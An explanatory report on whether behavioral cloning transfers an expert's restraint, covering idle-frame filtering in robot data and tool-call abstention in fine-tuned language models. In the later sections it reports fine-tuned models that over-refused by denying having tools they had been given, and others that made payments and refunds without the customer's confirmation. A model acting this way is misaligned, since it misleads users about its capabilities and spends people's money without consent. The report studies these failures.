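# Does cloning an expert's behavior copy the expert's restraint?

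## What is behavioral cloning, and what counts as an expert's restraint?

Behavioral cloning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Engineers record what the expert faced at each moment and what the expert did, then fit a model that predicts the expert's action from the situation. The model performs the task by doing what it predicts the expert would do. Behavioral cloning is a form of imitation learning, which covers all training from demonstrations rather than from a reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe behavioral cloning as the most widely used imitation learning method that needs only recordings and no further access to the expert.

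Part of an expert's skill, whether the expert is a person or another machine, is choosing not to act. For example, a driver lets a gap in the traffic go by, and an assistant asks which of two files the customer meant before deleting one. A copy made from recordings may not keep this part of the skill, because a decision not to act can leave very little in the recordings to copy.

### How the training works

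A situation here is the information the system has at a given moment, such as a camera image, a set of instrument readings, or the text of a conversation so far. An action is what the expert did next. A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or the probability of each action. The expert has a policy too, even if nobody could write it down.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes how data is collected when a person operates a robot by remote control. At each time step, the operator sees the situation and picks an action, the robot carries it out, and the software stores the situation and action as a pair. Before training, the pairs from all the runs go into one pool. The software shuffles the pool, takes a small batch, measures how badly the current policy predicts the expert's actions in that batch, and adjusts the policy's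 parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling, and the resulting policy is the clone.

Santana notes that this procedure treats each pair as independent, which ignores the links between one action and the next. If a driver shows restraint by waiting ten seconds, and the recorder runs at ten steps a second, the data will contain a hundred separate pairs with "do nothing" as the action, but none that represents the decision to wait.

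The usual measure of error is the log loss. In the form that Foster and colleagues use, slightly simplified, the clone is the policy

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i \mid x_h^i)}$$

where *n* is the number of recorded runs, *H* the number of steps in each, *x* a situation, *a* the action the expert took there, and π(*a* | *x*) the probability that the policy gives to that action. A policy that gave the expert's action probability 1 would add nothing to the sum at that step. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

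Suppose a log contains ten approaches to a yellow light that look exactly alike, and the driver stopped at seven of them and drove on at three. A policy that gives stopping a probability of 0.99 has a total loss of 13.89, nearly all of it from the three times the driver drove on. A policy that gives each action a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 6.93. The loss is lowest, at 6.11, when the policy gives stopping a probability of 0.7, which is how often the driver stopped.

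At the eleventh yellow light, the clone's action depends on how it chooses from its probabilities. It has a 70% chance of stopping if it draws an action at random from them, and it is certain to stop if it takes the most probable action. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (Pearce and Zhu, 2021) describes an agent for a shooting game that used both rules. The agent took the most probable movement because random draws made it jerk about, but it drew at random for reloading, jumping and firing because those actions seldom reached a probability of one half.

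Where actions are quantities such as speeds, engineers often instead minimize the squared distance between the predicted action and the expert's. Pearce and Zhu tried this for mouse movements and found that an agent with two possible paths would aim midway between them. For the same reason, a clone of a driver who sometimes stops and sometimes keeps going at 30 will drive through at some speed in between, which the driver never did.

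Neither measure includes outcomes or motives, so a wait that prevented a collision counts the same as one that happened because the driver was looking at a phone.

### Where the method comes from and where it is in use

An early example is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images, so it had no human driver to copy. For a later version, described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau had a person drive at about 4 miles per hour for some five minutes while the network learned to match the camera image to the person's steering. The network then drove by itself at up to 20 miles per hour. Soon afterwards Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, logged people at the controls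 of a flight simulator and turned the logs into an autopilot. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, report that in that experiment three people flew the same course 30 times each, which produced about 90,000 recorded events, and a program derived a separate set of rules from each person's log. Part of the appeal was that nobody had to interview the pilots. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, was interested in skills that people exercise without thinking. Cloning can copy such a skill without an explanation of it because it uses only recorded behavior, but that also means the data never included the pilot's reasons.

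Robotics is now a main use of behavioral cloning. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One of them, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data that people produced by remote control. The default way to adapt such a model to a particular robot is to train it further on demonstrations from that robot.

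The other main use of behavioral cloning is in language models, where it is called supervised fine-tuning. A developer takes a model already trained on a large amount of general text and trains it further on prompts paired with good responses. The situation is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this as behavior cloning on expert demonstrations, and the loss is the same log loss. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning underlies instruction tuning, adaptation to specialized fields, and safety tuning, which gives models many of their examples of refusing.

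However, few finished products are trained by cloning alone. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes cloning as the first stage of training, often followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of the model's own answers to guide further training. Kadam and Parsa report that reinforcement learning from robots already at work has recently become practical too. Cloning is therefore only one possible cause when a commercial chatbot or robot shows restraint or fails to.

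### The forms of restraint and the traces they leave

In this report, restraint means an expert's choice to wait, decline, ask, stop partway, do less, or avoid an available action. An abstention is a single decision not to act or not to answer. Datasets record these choices in quite different forms and omit some of them.

Declining and asking are the easy cases, at least when the expert responds in text. An administrator ordered to delete a folder that colleagues are still using writes back to refuse. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests language-model agents (models that act through software tools), includes an example of asking. The user wants a briefing written from a document that should be the approved 2024 draft. The file's metadata lists 2024, but the official registry lists 2025. The agent should raise the conflict with the user before writing anything. The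 refusal and the question are both text, so they enter a fine-tuning dataset as explicit labels, and the log loss trains on them as it does on any other response.

Stopping partway through a task doesn't always leave a label in the record. Liu and colleagues describe a user who tells a travel agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. A careful agent looks for the seat first and, if there is none, keeps the old booking. If the expert then writes to the user, the record contains a label for the stop. If the expert just closes the task, the record ends after the search, and no pair has stopping as its label unless someone has added an explicit "stop" action.

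Waiting is normally recorded as an idle action, a step in which the expert did nothing, whatever the reason. A character in a shooting game may stand still because the player is guarding a doorway or has gone to make tea. Pearce and Zhu collected 95 hours of strangers' play at 16 frames a second and filtered out the periods in which the player did not move. This is a sensible way to remove breaks, but a filter based only on movement also removes periods when the player stood still to guard something.

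When an expert shows restraint by doing less, the data contain an ordinary action of a smaller size. Bain and Sammut's autopilot had rules that called for a gentle pull on the stick in some conditions and a harder one in others, under labels such as "pitch up 1" and "pitch up 5". The restraint of the gentle pull is in the data, but only a learner that can compare the two pulls can detect it. Their rule-building program could not, because it treated 1 and 5 as different labels with no order between them.

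The training data contain no examples of an action the expert never takes. The flight log had a column for the rudder, which Bain and Sammut list as "not used". The log alone doesn't show whether the pilots avoided the rudder, didn't need it, or couldn't move it. ALVINN is a more extreme case because all 30 of its outputs were steering directions, so it could not brake. If a driver had braked for a cyclist, the network would have received only a steering direction. Pomerleau listed stopping for obstacles among future extensions.

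Whether an expert's restraint appears in the recorded data depends on the recorder as well as on the form of the restraint. The flight simulator logged an entry only when the pilot changed a control, so a pilot who watched the instruments and decided to leave the stick alone produced no entry. A recorder running at a fixed rate would have stored the same decision as a series of idle actions.

### What it means for restraint to transfer

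Suppose an expert handles 1,000 refund requests and declines 50, each time because the customer has altered the receipt. Saying that a clone has learned this restraint could mean three things.

The weakest standard, transfer of rate, requires only that the clone abstain as often as the expert. A clone that declined 5 percent of requests at random would meet it, though on average it would catch only two or three of the 50 altered receipts.

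A stronger meaning is that the clone abstains in the same situations as the expert, declining those 50 requests and paying the rest. This is transfer of situations, and it may be enough for a clone that only receives requests like the recorded ones.

The strongest form of copying is transfer of reasons, in which the clone abstains for the same reason as the expert and so gets new situations right as well. Suppose all 50 altered receipts were photographs and all the honest ones were PDF files. A clone that declines every photograph would match the expert on all 1,000 original requests, so those requests can't reveal that it lacks the expert's reason. It would then pay out on the first altered PDF and refuse the first honest customer who submits a photograph.

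There is some theoretical reason to expect cloning to copy the two weaker kinds of restraint. Foster and colleagues prove that if the set of candidate policies Π is finite and includes the expert's own, then after training on *n* expert runs, the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's and the expert's distributions over entire runs is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/*n*, with probability at least 1 − δ. An entire run includes the moments when the expert held back, so with enough runs the clone should match both how often the expert did so and in which situations. But requiring Π to include the expert's policy is a strong condition, which fails if the expert acted on something the clone cannot see. The bound is also loose when *n* is small, which is when a clone's errors are most likely to lead it into situations the expert never entered. Finally, the theorem covers only the same task in the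 same environment, so it guarantees nothing about altered PDFs.

People who have built clones tend to be sceptical that cloning copies the expert's reasons. Bain and Sammut observed that their clones had no representation of goals, only rules from situation to action, and could fail entirely outside the range of the recorded flights. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form and leaves judgment to reinforcement learning against a checkable result, though this is a rule of thumb, not a finding. Bain and Sammut were describing rules that a program derived from a single pilot's log, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about why people refuse things before cloning starts, and may already have learned the reason.

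### Why a test needs matched pairs

A clone that paid all 1,000 refunds would agree with the expert 95 percent of the time. On a test with equal numbers of altered and honest receipts, its agreement would fall to 50 percent, which is still a high score for a clone that doesn't distinguish between them. A clone that refused every refund would also score 50 percent on that test.

Building the test from pairs of cases solves this problem. Acting is right in one case and wrong in the other, and the clone scores only if it gets both right. A clone that always acts or always refuses gets half the cases right but passes no pairs. A clone that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* is right with probability *p* when it should act and 1 − *p* when it shouldn't, so it passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most a quarter.

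Liu and colleagues built AgentAbstain this way, with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ by a single change to the user's request, the state of the environment or the available tools, so any difference in what the agent does must come from that change. When the task is to change something, software checks whether the agent made the critical change, so an agent that cancels the flight and then apologises does not count as having abstained. One of the scores counts an abstention only if the agent completed the other task in the pair, because an agent that cannot do the task at all may look restrained.

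What a pair of test requests can show depends on what the two requests have in common. In the refund case, one pair is an honest photograph and an altered photograph, and the other is an honest PDF and an altered PDF. The clone that goes by whether the file is a photograph declines both requests in the first pair and pays both in the second. It gets two of the four requests right but neither pair, which exposes a fault that didn't show anywhere in the original record.

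AgentAbstain sets the right answer to each task when the task is built, without using any expert's behavior. Language models wrote the task pairs, and three human annotators each checked a sample of 100 and rated 94 to 98 percent of them well designed. A poor score may mean that an agent failed to copy its expert's restraint, or that the expert had none to copy. Distinguishing the two would require the expert's own answers to both halves of each pair.

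## Does the record of an expert's work show when they held back?

A clone learns only from the record of the expert's work. Much of the expert's restraint never gets into that record, and engineers delete some of the rest before training starts.

### Choices that leave no entry

A log seldom lists the options the expert turned down. If a support worker considers a refund, decides against it and offers a replacement, the log shows a replacement, just as it would if the worker had never thought of a refund. Logs of language-model experts are a partial exception. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), an action can include the model's written reasoning as well as its tool use, so an option that the expert considered in writing and rejected can become part of the label.

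Public text has a similar gap. Someone who reads a question on a forum and doesn't know the answer usually moves on without posting. If 500 people read the question and three reply, the page holds three answers and no record of the readers who realized they didn't know the answer. A model fine-tuned on questions and posted answers is therefore trained on few examples of "I don't know". Interview and help-desk transcripts probably contain more of them, because people admit ignorance when someone asks them directly.

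Training pipelines for language-model agents often keep only the runs that completed the task. Li and colleagues compare their method with a fine-tuning baseline that uses a larger model's attempts at software repair, but only those whose final code passes the project's tests. This filter discards runs in which the agent stops to report that the request contradicts itself, along with runs in which it breaks the code.

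Suppose an expert model faces 100 ambiguous requests. It asks for clarification on 40 and guesses on the other 60, and half of its guesses are right. The filter keeps the 30 correct guesses and none of the questions, so in the clone's training data the expert always guesses. The harm depends on the tasks. Li and colleagues train on real software issues that come with tests for a correct repair, where stopping is probably seldom the right answer. The filter would do more harm on a company's everyday requests, some of which an agent should refuse. One remedy is to mark in advance the tasks where stopping counts as success, as AgentAbstain does for testing.

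Robot training often uses the same filter. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen, Brakel and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard recipe that starts from successful demonstrations and adds only the robot's own successful attempts. If a robot puts down a cracked glass instead of placing it on the rack, that attempt counts as a failure and is left out.

### One label for many kinds of pause

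Even when the record shows a pause, it usually doesn't show the reason. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a clone that learned the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing. The players' most common action was to do nothing, with no key press or mouse movement in 35 percent of their actions. A player might have been waiting for something in the game to finish, pausing between actions, or fetching a glass of water.

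People who operate robots by remote control also pause because of the equipment. In *MoMaGen*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected demonstrations in a simulator and found that operators hesitated before grasping because they had trouble judging depth on the screen. One of the policies they trained received three-dimensional data from depth cameras, so it would have inherited caution about a distance it could measure. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) gives a rough measure of the equipment's effect, using a model that adjusted remote-control recordings to the pace of people who demonstrate with a handheld device. The model sped up the arm by a factor of 1.57 near grasps and releases and 1.28 in between, so remote operators slow down more around a grasp than people using the handheld device.

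Even a machine expert produces several kinds of idle actions. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) trained experts by reinforcement learning to play Crafter, a simple survival game, and recorded 20,000 runs. About half of the actions were idle. Nearly half of those idle actions came while the character slept, but others were protective, as when it stood beside a stone that blocked a skeleton's arrows.

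Robots reproduce pauses from their training data. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) reports on four models trained on 100 demonstrations each, with pauses and detours in 0, 20, 50 or 80 percent of them. Robots trained on the sets with pauses and detours tended to follow the detours and spent more time waiting. Because the same demonstrations contained both, the experiment can't show that the pauses alone caused the extra waiting.

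### The robot arm that never started

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how a meaningless pause in demonstrations affects the policies trained on them. A low-cost robot arm had to pick up a green ball, ignore two red ones, and put the green ball in a basket. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations by remote control at 30 frames a second. They lasted 17 seconds on average and began with a pause before the operator moved. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on sets of 12 to 200 demonstrations and scored 1,340 attempts on the physical arm, each limited to 30 seconds.

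In 282 episodes the arm never started because the policy sent commands that stayed close to the starting pose. The worst case was Diffusion Policy, which produces a sequence of movements by refining random noise in steps. Trained on the original demonstrations, it failed to start in 106 of 110 episodes. Cowling then cut the idle lead-in from each demonstration, a median of 2.8 seconds, and retrained Diffusion Policy with the same settings. The retrained policy failed to start in 15 of 150 episodes, and nine of those 15 were with models trained on only 12 demonstrations. Successes rose from 3 in 110 to 49 in 150.

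Across all 200 demonstrations, the operator's delay, which had nothing to do with restraint, produced nearly 18,000 frames in which the arm was at its starting pose and the label was to stay there. The operator eventually moved for a reason that was not in the images. When the arm stays put, the next image is almost the same, so the policy is likely to make the same prediction again.

SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model that Cowling trained only on the untrimmed demonstrations, failed to start in 94 of 200 episodes. When it started, it took a median of 3.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for Diffusion Policy after trimming. The lead-in is the likely cause here too, but Cowling has not yet retrained SmolVLA on trimmed data to check. The data cannot be the whole explanation, because four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds failed to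 start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 episodes.

The other two policies, ACT (a smaller network trained from scratch) and π0.5 (a successor to π0), learned from the same untrimmed recordings but started in all 610 of their episodes in the main comparison. ACT did show a trace of the delay, as its median starting time rose from 0.6 seconds with 12 demonstrations to 1.3 seconds with 200.

Cowling suggests the difference may depend on how far ahead a policy predicts. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds of movement at a time. For the first frames of a typical demonstration, that whole stretch falls inside the lead-in, so the correct prediction is to stay still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, which usually includes the start of the movement. But π0.5 predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze, so prediction length cannot be the full explanation.

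Cowling also tested the trimmed and untrimmed models on different days, with random seeds that did not always match. An untrimmed control tested alongside the trimmed models still failed to start in 9 of 10 episodes, which makes a change in the equipment unlikely. But two further untrimmed models, retrained with a running average of their weights, failed to start in only 8 of 20. The tests took place in dimmer light than the recordings, and in brighter light the untrimmed Diffusion Policy models started in 16 of 50 episodes instead of 2 of 50. These differences are too small to account for the whole fall from 96 to 10 percent. But the study covers only one task, one arm and one operator, and the effect may be much smaller on other robots.

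### What engineers delete

*OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced an openly available model for controlling robots, reports the same failure. Every demonstration in BridgeData V2, a widely used dataset, began with an action made up entirely of zeros, and a model trained on the raw data often predicted zeros and froze. The developers cleaned the data for their own model, but they could not retrain RT-2-X, a proprietary model they wanted to compare it with. They therefore had RT-2-X always carry out its second most likely action, because the most likely one was often to do nothing. This got the robot moving, but it would also override the model whenever staying still was right.

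The Minecraft clone had a milder version of the problem. According to *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, early versions often did nothing 95 percent of the time, while the people they copied did nothing 35 percent of the time. They held back too much to meet even the weakest standard, transfer of rate. Removing idle frames from the training data generally helped, and the clone crafted more items.

Many pipelines now routinely remove idle steps. openpi's *Training on DROID*, a guide to training π0.5 on a large robot dataset, reports that filtering improves performance significantly and attributes the idle steps partly to the operators' virtual-reality controls. *SCAP* (2026), a study of pretraining for robot policies, removes nearly motionless steps wherever they occur in a demonstration. The filtering rules differ considerably in what they keep.

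| Source | Idle steps removed | Idle steps kept |
|---|---|---|
| *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, best-performing rule | Runs of three or more | Runs of one or two |
| Park and colleagues | Runs shorter than 20, and all steps during sleep | Longer runs while awake |
| Li and colleagues, for MoMaGen | Any five-step interval in which every joint changes by less than 0.001 | Shorter pauses |
| openpi | Steps where the next sequence of actions would be largely idle | Brief pauses, and the last moments before movement resumes |
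| *SCAP* | Steps with less than 0.0001 radians of joint movement and 0.0001 metres of gripper movement | Almost none |
| Cowling | The lead-in before the first movement | All later pauses |

The Minecraft rule removes long pauses and keeps the shortest, while the Crafter rule removes short pauses and keeps the longest. Keeping long pauses makes sense in Crafter because its expert is a machine, which takes no breaks except when its character sleeps. The same rule applied to people playing Minecraft would keep the pauses when they left the game to get water.

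Deleting the frames in which an expert waits can also make the record show the opposite of restraint. Suppose an operator lowers a cup, holds still until the liquid settles, and then lets go. Under the rule in *SCAP*, each remaining frame takes the next remaining frame as its target, so the last frame before the wait now leads straight to letting go, as if the operator had never paused.

A clone can still idle after every idle frame has been deleted from its training data. One version of the Minecraft clone, which predicted each key separately, did nothing on many steps. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* explains why with an example in which half of the players move forward and attack, and the other half move left and drop an item. A clone that treats the four keys as independent will press each with a probability of one half, so one time in sixteen it will press none of them, which no player did.

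### Whether deliberate pauses survive

Like the filter on the shooting-game recordings, any rule based only on movement can remove deliberate pauses. The resulting harm to the clone is harder to estimate.

Chen and colleagues have the most direct evidence that filtering can hurt. In nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, they counted the robot as idling when its joints barely moved for a set period. With their main policy, trained on unfiltered demonstrations, 84.9 percent of failed episodes contained idling. They then removed small actions from the data and had the robot carry out 40 predicted steps between observations instead of 20. The share of failed episodes with idling fell to 3.5 percent, but overall performance often got worse, even after extensive tuning. They attribute this to the filter removing examples of precision along with the pauses, since people make small movements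 at the difficult points of a task. This is plausible, but acting for longer between observations could also reduce precision, and the experiment doesn't separate the two changes.

Idling also doesn't prove that the record contained pauses. Chen and colleagues trained a robot hand to insert a connector, using demonstrations from a reinforcement-learning expert that never paused. The hand still idled in 90 percent of its failures. The researchers suggest that it idled because of the move from simulation to a real robot, or because the policy could not distinguish between situations that looked nearly the same.

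Unusually, Park and colleagues designed their filter to keep deliberate waiting. They say removing all idle actions would hinder behavior such as sheltering from hostile creatures. Their filter cut idle actions from about 50 percent of the data to 3 percent and raised the clone's score from 95.48 to 97.68. But they compared it only with no filtering, so the result doesn't show that keeping the long waits helped. The score is also based on 22 achievements in the game, such as making tools, and doesn't directly measure whether the character waits at the right moments. The Minecraft comparison included a version with every idle frame removed, but it measured crafting and the number of idle actions.

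None of these studies measured whether a clone trained on filtered data still waits where the expert waited on purpose. To test this, someone would need to mark the deliberate pauses in the recordings. Researchers could then train one clone on all the data, another on data without idle steps, and a third on data without idle steps except the marked pauses. They could score each clone on matched pairs of situations, such as a Minecraft furnace that is still smelting, where the clone should wait, and one that has just finished, where it should act.

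Until someone runs such a test, a narrow cut like Cowling's looks safer than a general filter, because it keeps every pause after the first movement. It would still wrongly remove the opening pause from demonstrations in which the operator waited for a colleague's hand to leave the table before starting.

### When doing nothing is the commonest label

Abstention is usually rare in a log with one entry per request, such as the one with 50 declined refunds in 1,000. But if a recorder runs at a fixed rate, doing nothing can be the most common label, as it was for the Minecraft players.

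A more extreme case is an assistant that watches live video and speaks when it has something useful to say. If it decides twice a second whether to speak, and the expert spoke once a minute, 119 of every 120 labels are silence. A clone that never spoke would agree with the expert more than 99 percent of the time. This reverses the problem with refunds, because the clone has to learn the rare moments when it should act.

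Data with many idle labels can contain little restraint. In the Crafter recordings, only about 6 percent of the idle steps outside sleep belonged to runs long enough to pass the filter, and not all of those were strategic. Driving in traffic would produce a similar imbalance. If a recorder logs ten steps a second, a driver who spends eight minutes of a commute standing in queues produces 4,800 idle actions. Pausing for two seconds to let a cyclist go first adds 20 more with the same label.

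## What does the training objective teach about a rare decision not to act?

Even if the record includes every case where the expert abstained, those cases may be a small share of it, and the clone may lack some of the information the expert had. The clone then learns only how often the expert abstained among cases that look alike to it, as in the yellow-light example, and it may never abstain itself.

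### The rate among cases that look alike

Suppose an expert received 10,000 requests and declined 500. A visible flag marked 1,000 of the requests, and the expert declined 400 of those. The other 100 declined requests were among the 9,000 without a flag. The expert decided each case after a phone call that nobody recorded, so to the clone all flagged requests look the same, and so do all unflagged ones.

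If the expert abstained in *k* of *m* cases that look alike, and the clone gives abstention the probability *q* in each of them, the total log loss is

$$k \log \frac{1}{q} + (m-k) \log \frac{1}{1-q}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives *q* = *k*/*m*. With enough training, the clone will give abstention a probability of 0.4 in flagged cases and 1/90 (about 0.011) in the rest.

The log loss penalizes a clone for underestimating the probability of abstention, even though abstention is rare. A clone that gave abstention a probability of 0.001 in flagged cases would have a loss of about 2,764 on them, compared with 673 at 0.4. The abstentions disappear if the clone then always picks the most likely action, because the probability of abstaining never reaches one half. It still agrees with the expert 95 percent of the time.

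If the clone chooses its actions at random according to its probabilities, it abstains 500 times on average, as often as the expert. But only about 161 of those abstentions match the expert's, 160 of them in flagged cases. Declining 5 percent of all requests at random would match 25. The clone still misses about 339 of the expert's abstentions and declines about 339 requests that the expert accepted.

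Real models can also score about the same on correct actions but differ in how often they correctly abstain. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared language models on requests that needed a tool, such as a weather service, and on requests that no available tool could serve. When a tool was needed, Mistral-7B made the right call 54.5 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 55.5 percent. When no available tool could serve the request, Mistral-7B correctly made no call 46 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 79 percent.

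### Deciding when abstention is worth it

A clone can use its probabilities in a better way if someone says what mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that abstaining is right, *C* the cost of a wrong act, and *c* the cost of a needless abstention. Acting has an expected cost of *pC*, and abstaining has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c}{C+c}$$

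This is a form of Chow's rule, which comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. If a wrong act is nine times as bad as a needless abstention, the threshold is 0.1. The clone then abstains in all 1,000 flagged cases and acts in all the others. It abstains in 400 of the 500 cases that call for abstention, but also in 600 that don't.

| How the clone decides | Expert's abstentions matched | Needless abstentions | Agreement with the expert | Total cost if *C* = 9*c* |
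|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the likeliest action | 0 | 0 | 95% | 4,500*c* |
| Draws at random | about 161 | about 339 | 93.2% | about 3,390*c* |
| Abstains when *p* is above 0.1 | 400 | 600 | 93% | 1,500*c* |
| Always abstains | 500 | 9,500 | 5% | 9,500*c* |

The clone with the lowest cost agrees with the expert less often than the clone that never abstains, so a developer who chose the clone that agrees most often would pick one with three times the cost.

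The demonstrations do not include the values of *C* and *c*. A log of declined refunds looks the same whether a wrong refund costs the shop $20 or $2,000. When an expert was unsure, the choice partly reflects how the expert weighed the costs, but recovering that weighting would require knowing how unsure the expert was, so someone else has to set the costs. A rough estimate may be enough, since in this example the clone behaves the same way for any ratio of *C* to *c* between 1.5 and 89.

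The rule also needs an accurate *p*. If a new fraud filter began flagging thousands of ordinary requests, the true *p* among flagged cases might fall to 5 percent. The clone would still use 40 percent and decline them all. *T-Lens* (2026), which describes a method for blocking a language model's unsuitable tool calls, reports that the method's thresholds need recalibration when the mix of queries shifts.

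A language model may still act at the wrong times even when it is told the downside of acting. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested seven models and found that, on a fixed budget, they used calls on the wrong requests and exceeded their own limits. A small estimator trained on a model's internal state was better than the model's own report at predicting whether a tool was needed. This is some reason to estimate *p* separately and apply the threshold in ordinary software.

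### Giving abstentions more weight

Developers can also build the costs into training. Reweighting multiplies the loss on every abstention by some factor *w*. Among cases where the expert abstained at rate *p*, the clone's best probability then becomes

$$\frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

which is above one half exactly when *p* is above 1/(1 + *w*). If *w* equals *C*/*c*, this is the same threshold as in the cost rule. With a weight of 9, the clone's probability of abstaining rises to 0.86 in flagged cases and 0.09 in the others. A clone that takes the likeliest action will now abstain in the flagged cases and nowhere else.

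But this works only if the clone takes its most likely action. A clone that samples from the reweighted probabilities would abstain about 1,680 times. About 1,330 of those abstentions would be needless, many of them in cases with no flag. The total cost would be about 2,660*c*, well above the cost rule's 1,500*c*. A developer whose model samples its responses would do better not to reweight the probabilities and to apply a threshold afterwards.

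Resampling changes the counts instead of the weights. A developer can include each abstention nine times, or keep only one in nine of the cases where the expert acted. The second method discards more than 8,400 examples of how to do the job. Developers also resample when they delete idle frames from robot recordings to make the clone act more.

Neither method adds information, so no weight will let the clone tell the 400 flagged requests that the expert declined from the 600 that the expert accepted. Someone would have to record the phone calls for that. Reweighting may also do little in a large network that can memorize its training cases one by one, because if the network already predicts every recorded action almost perfectly, the weights have hardly any loss to multiply.

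### Changing the mix of training data

Experiments with tool-using language models show what happens when developers change the share of abstentions. Much of the early work started from the dataset in *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024), which pairs 60,000 requests with tool calls. The researchers' software ran every call and discarded those that failed. A language model then removed calls whose results did not fit the request, including calls made for infeasible requests, which left a dataset where every answer was a call.

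Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, found that fine-tuning on this dataset made small models better at calling tools but worse at making no call when no tool fitted. To counter this, they took 7,500 of the examples, removed the correct tool from the list of available tools, and replaced the answer with an empty list. They then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on sets of 10,000 examples, varying the share of altered ones. As that share rose, the model got better at declining and worse at calling. The overall score was highest when about 10 percent of the examples were altered.

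That figure is sometimes a useful starting point, but Lin and colleagues offer it only as a reference, since the best share may change with the model and the data. The best share also depends on the test. They used the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, whose overall score is a weighted average of several categories. Those weights serve as *C* and *c*, so a developer who would set *C* and *c* differently should expect a different best share.

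Newer work finds that the content of the abstentions can matter more than their share. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on about 21,000 examples drawn from public datasets and a simulated office. About 8 percent of the examples contained stock refusals, such as a statement that the assistant has no suitable tool. This is close to the share that worked best for Lin and colleagues, but the model almost stopped using tools. On 400 simple requests that the original model had always answered with a tool call, the fine-tuned model made no call in 374, and in 255 of those it denied having the tool it had just been given. It still succeeded 99 percent of the time on tasks like those in the simulated office, so the failure did not show there.

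Kovalenko and Redchych then tried three other mixes. For the first, they removed the stock refusals and capped the number of public examples that began without a tool call. The other two were versions of this cleaned mix. In one, a tenth of the office tasks lacked the necessary tool. The other included 1,500 near misses, in which the available tools concerned the right topic but could not do the job. They tested each model on the Berkeley benchmark and on 547 tasks in an online shop that was not used in training.

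| Training data | Correct calls | Correctly made no call | Payments, cancellations and refunds without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.0% | 88.8% | 7 |
| Stock refusals left in | 31.4% | 95.8% | 37 |
| Cleaned mix | 84.8% | 75.0% | 24 |
| Cleaned mix, with missing tools | 87.0% | 75.0% | 42 |
| Cleaned mix, with near misses | 86.7% | 89.6% | 64 |

Training on near misses helped the model decline the benchmark's unsuitable tools, but training on examples with a missing tool did not. The model seems to have learned the particular cue in each set of examples instead of a general readiness to decline. The near misses also improved declining without the loss of correct calls that Lin and colleagues had seen, so better declining does not always reduce correct calls. However, the same model became much more likely to spend a customer's money without asking. Kovalenko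 and Redchych suggest that contrasting "this tool fits" with "this tool does not fit" improved the model's decision about whether to call a tool but made it less likely to ask for confirmation before calling it.

### Cloning compared with training on preferences

Training with log loss shows the clone what the expert did but never marks an alternative as wrong. Preference training does, by giving the model two responses to the same request and training it to favor the better one. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) compared the two approaches on requests where the right response was to call a tool, ask for missing information, or say that no available tool could help.

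They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters in three ways. One version learned from existing tool-use data. Another learned from the same kind of data with examples of asking and declining mixed in, at a ratio of two calls to one abstention, which had worked best. A third learned from the existing data and then had preference training. In the test, each model had to choose among four written responses, and the researchers counted the one to which it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length in their main score. Their confusion tables give these counts:

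| Training | Correct decisions to call, of 1,295 | Wrong decisions to call, of 2,357 | Right kind of abstention, of 2,357 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data | 1,261 | 1,275 | 506 |
| With abstention examples | 1,143 | 566 | 1,272 |
| With preference training | 992 | 365 | 1,531 |

Adding abstentions to the cloning data removed more than half of the wrong calls, but also 118 correct ones. Preference training removed another 201 wrong calls and another 151 correct ones. On this test, preference training is the better choice if a wrong call is at least three quarters as bad as a missed one.

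The test is unusual, though, because abstaining is right in 65 percent of its cases. If the same error rates held in the example with 10,000 requests, where abstaining is right in 5 percent, preference training would prevent about 43 more wrong calls than cloning with abstention examples, but it would also miss about 1,100 more correct ones. A wrong call would have to be about 26 times as harmful as a missed one to justify preference training.

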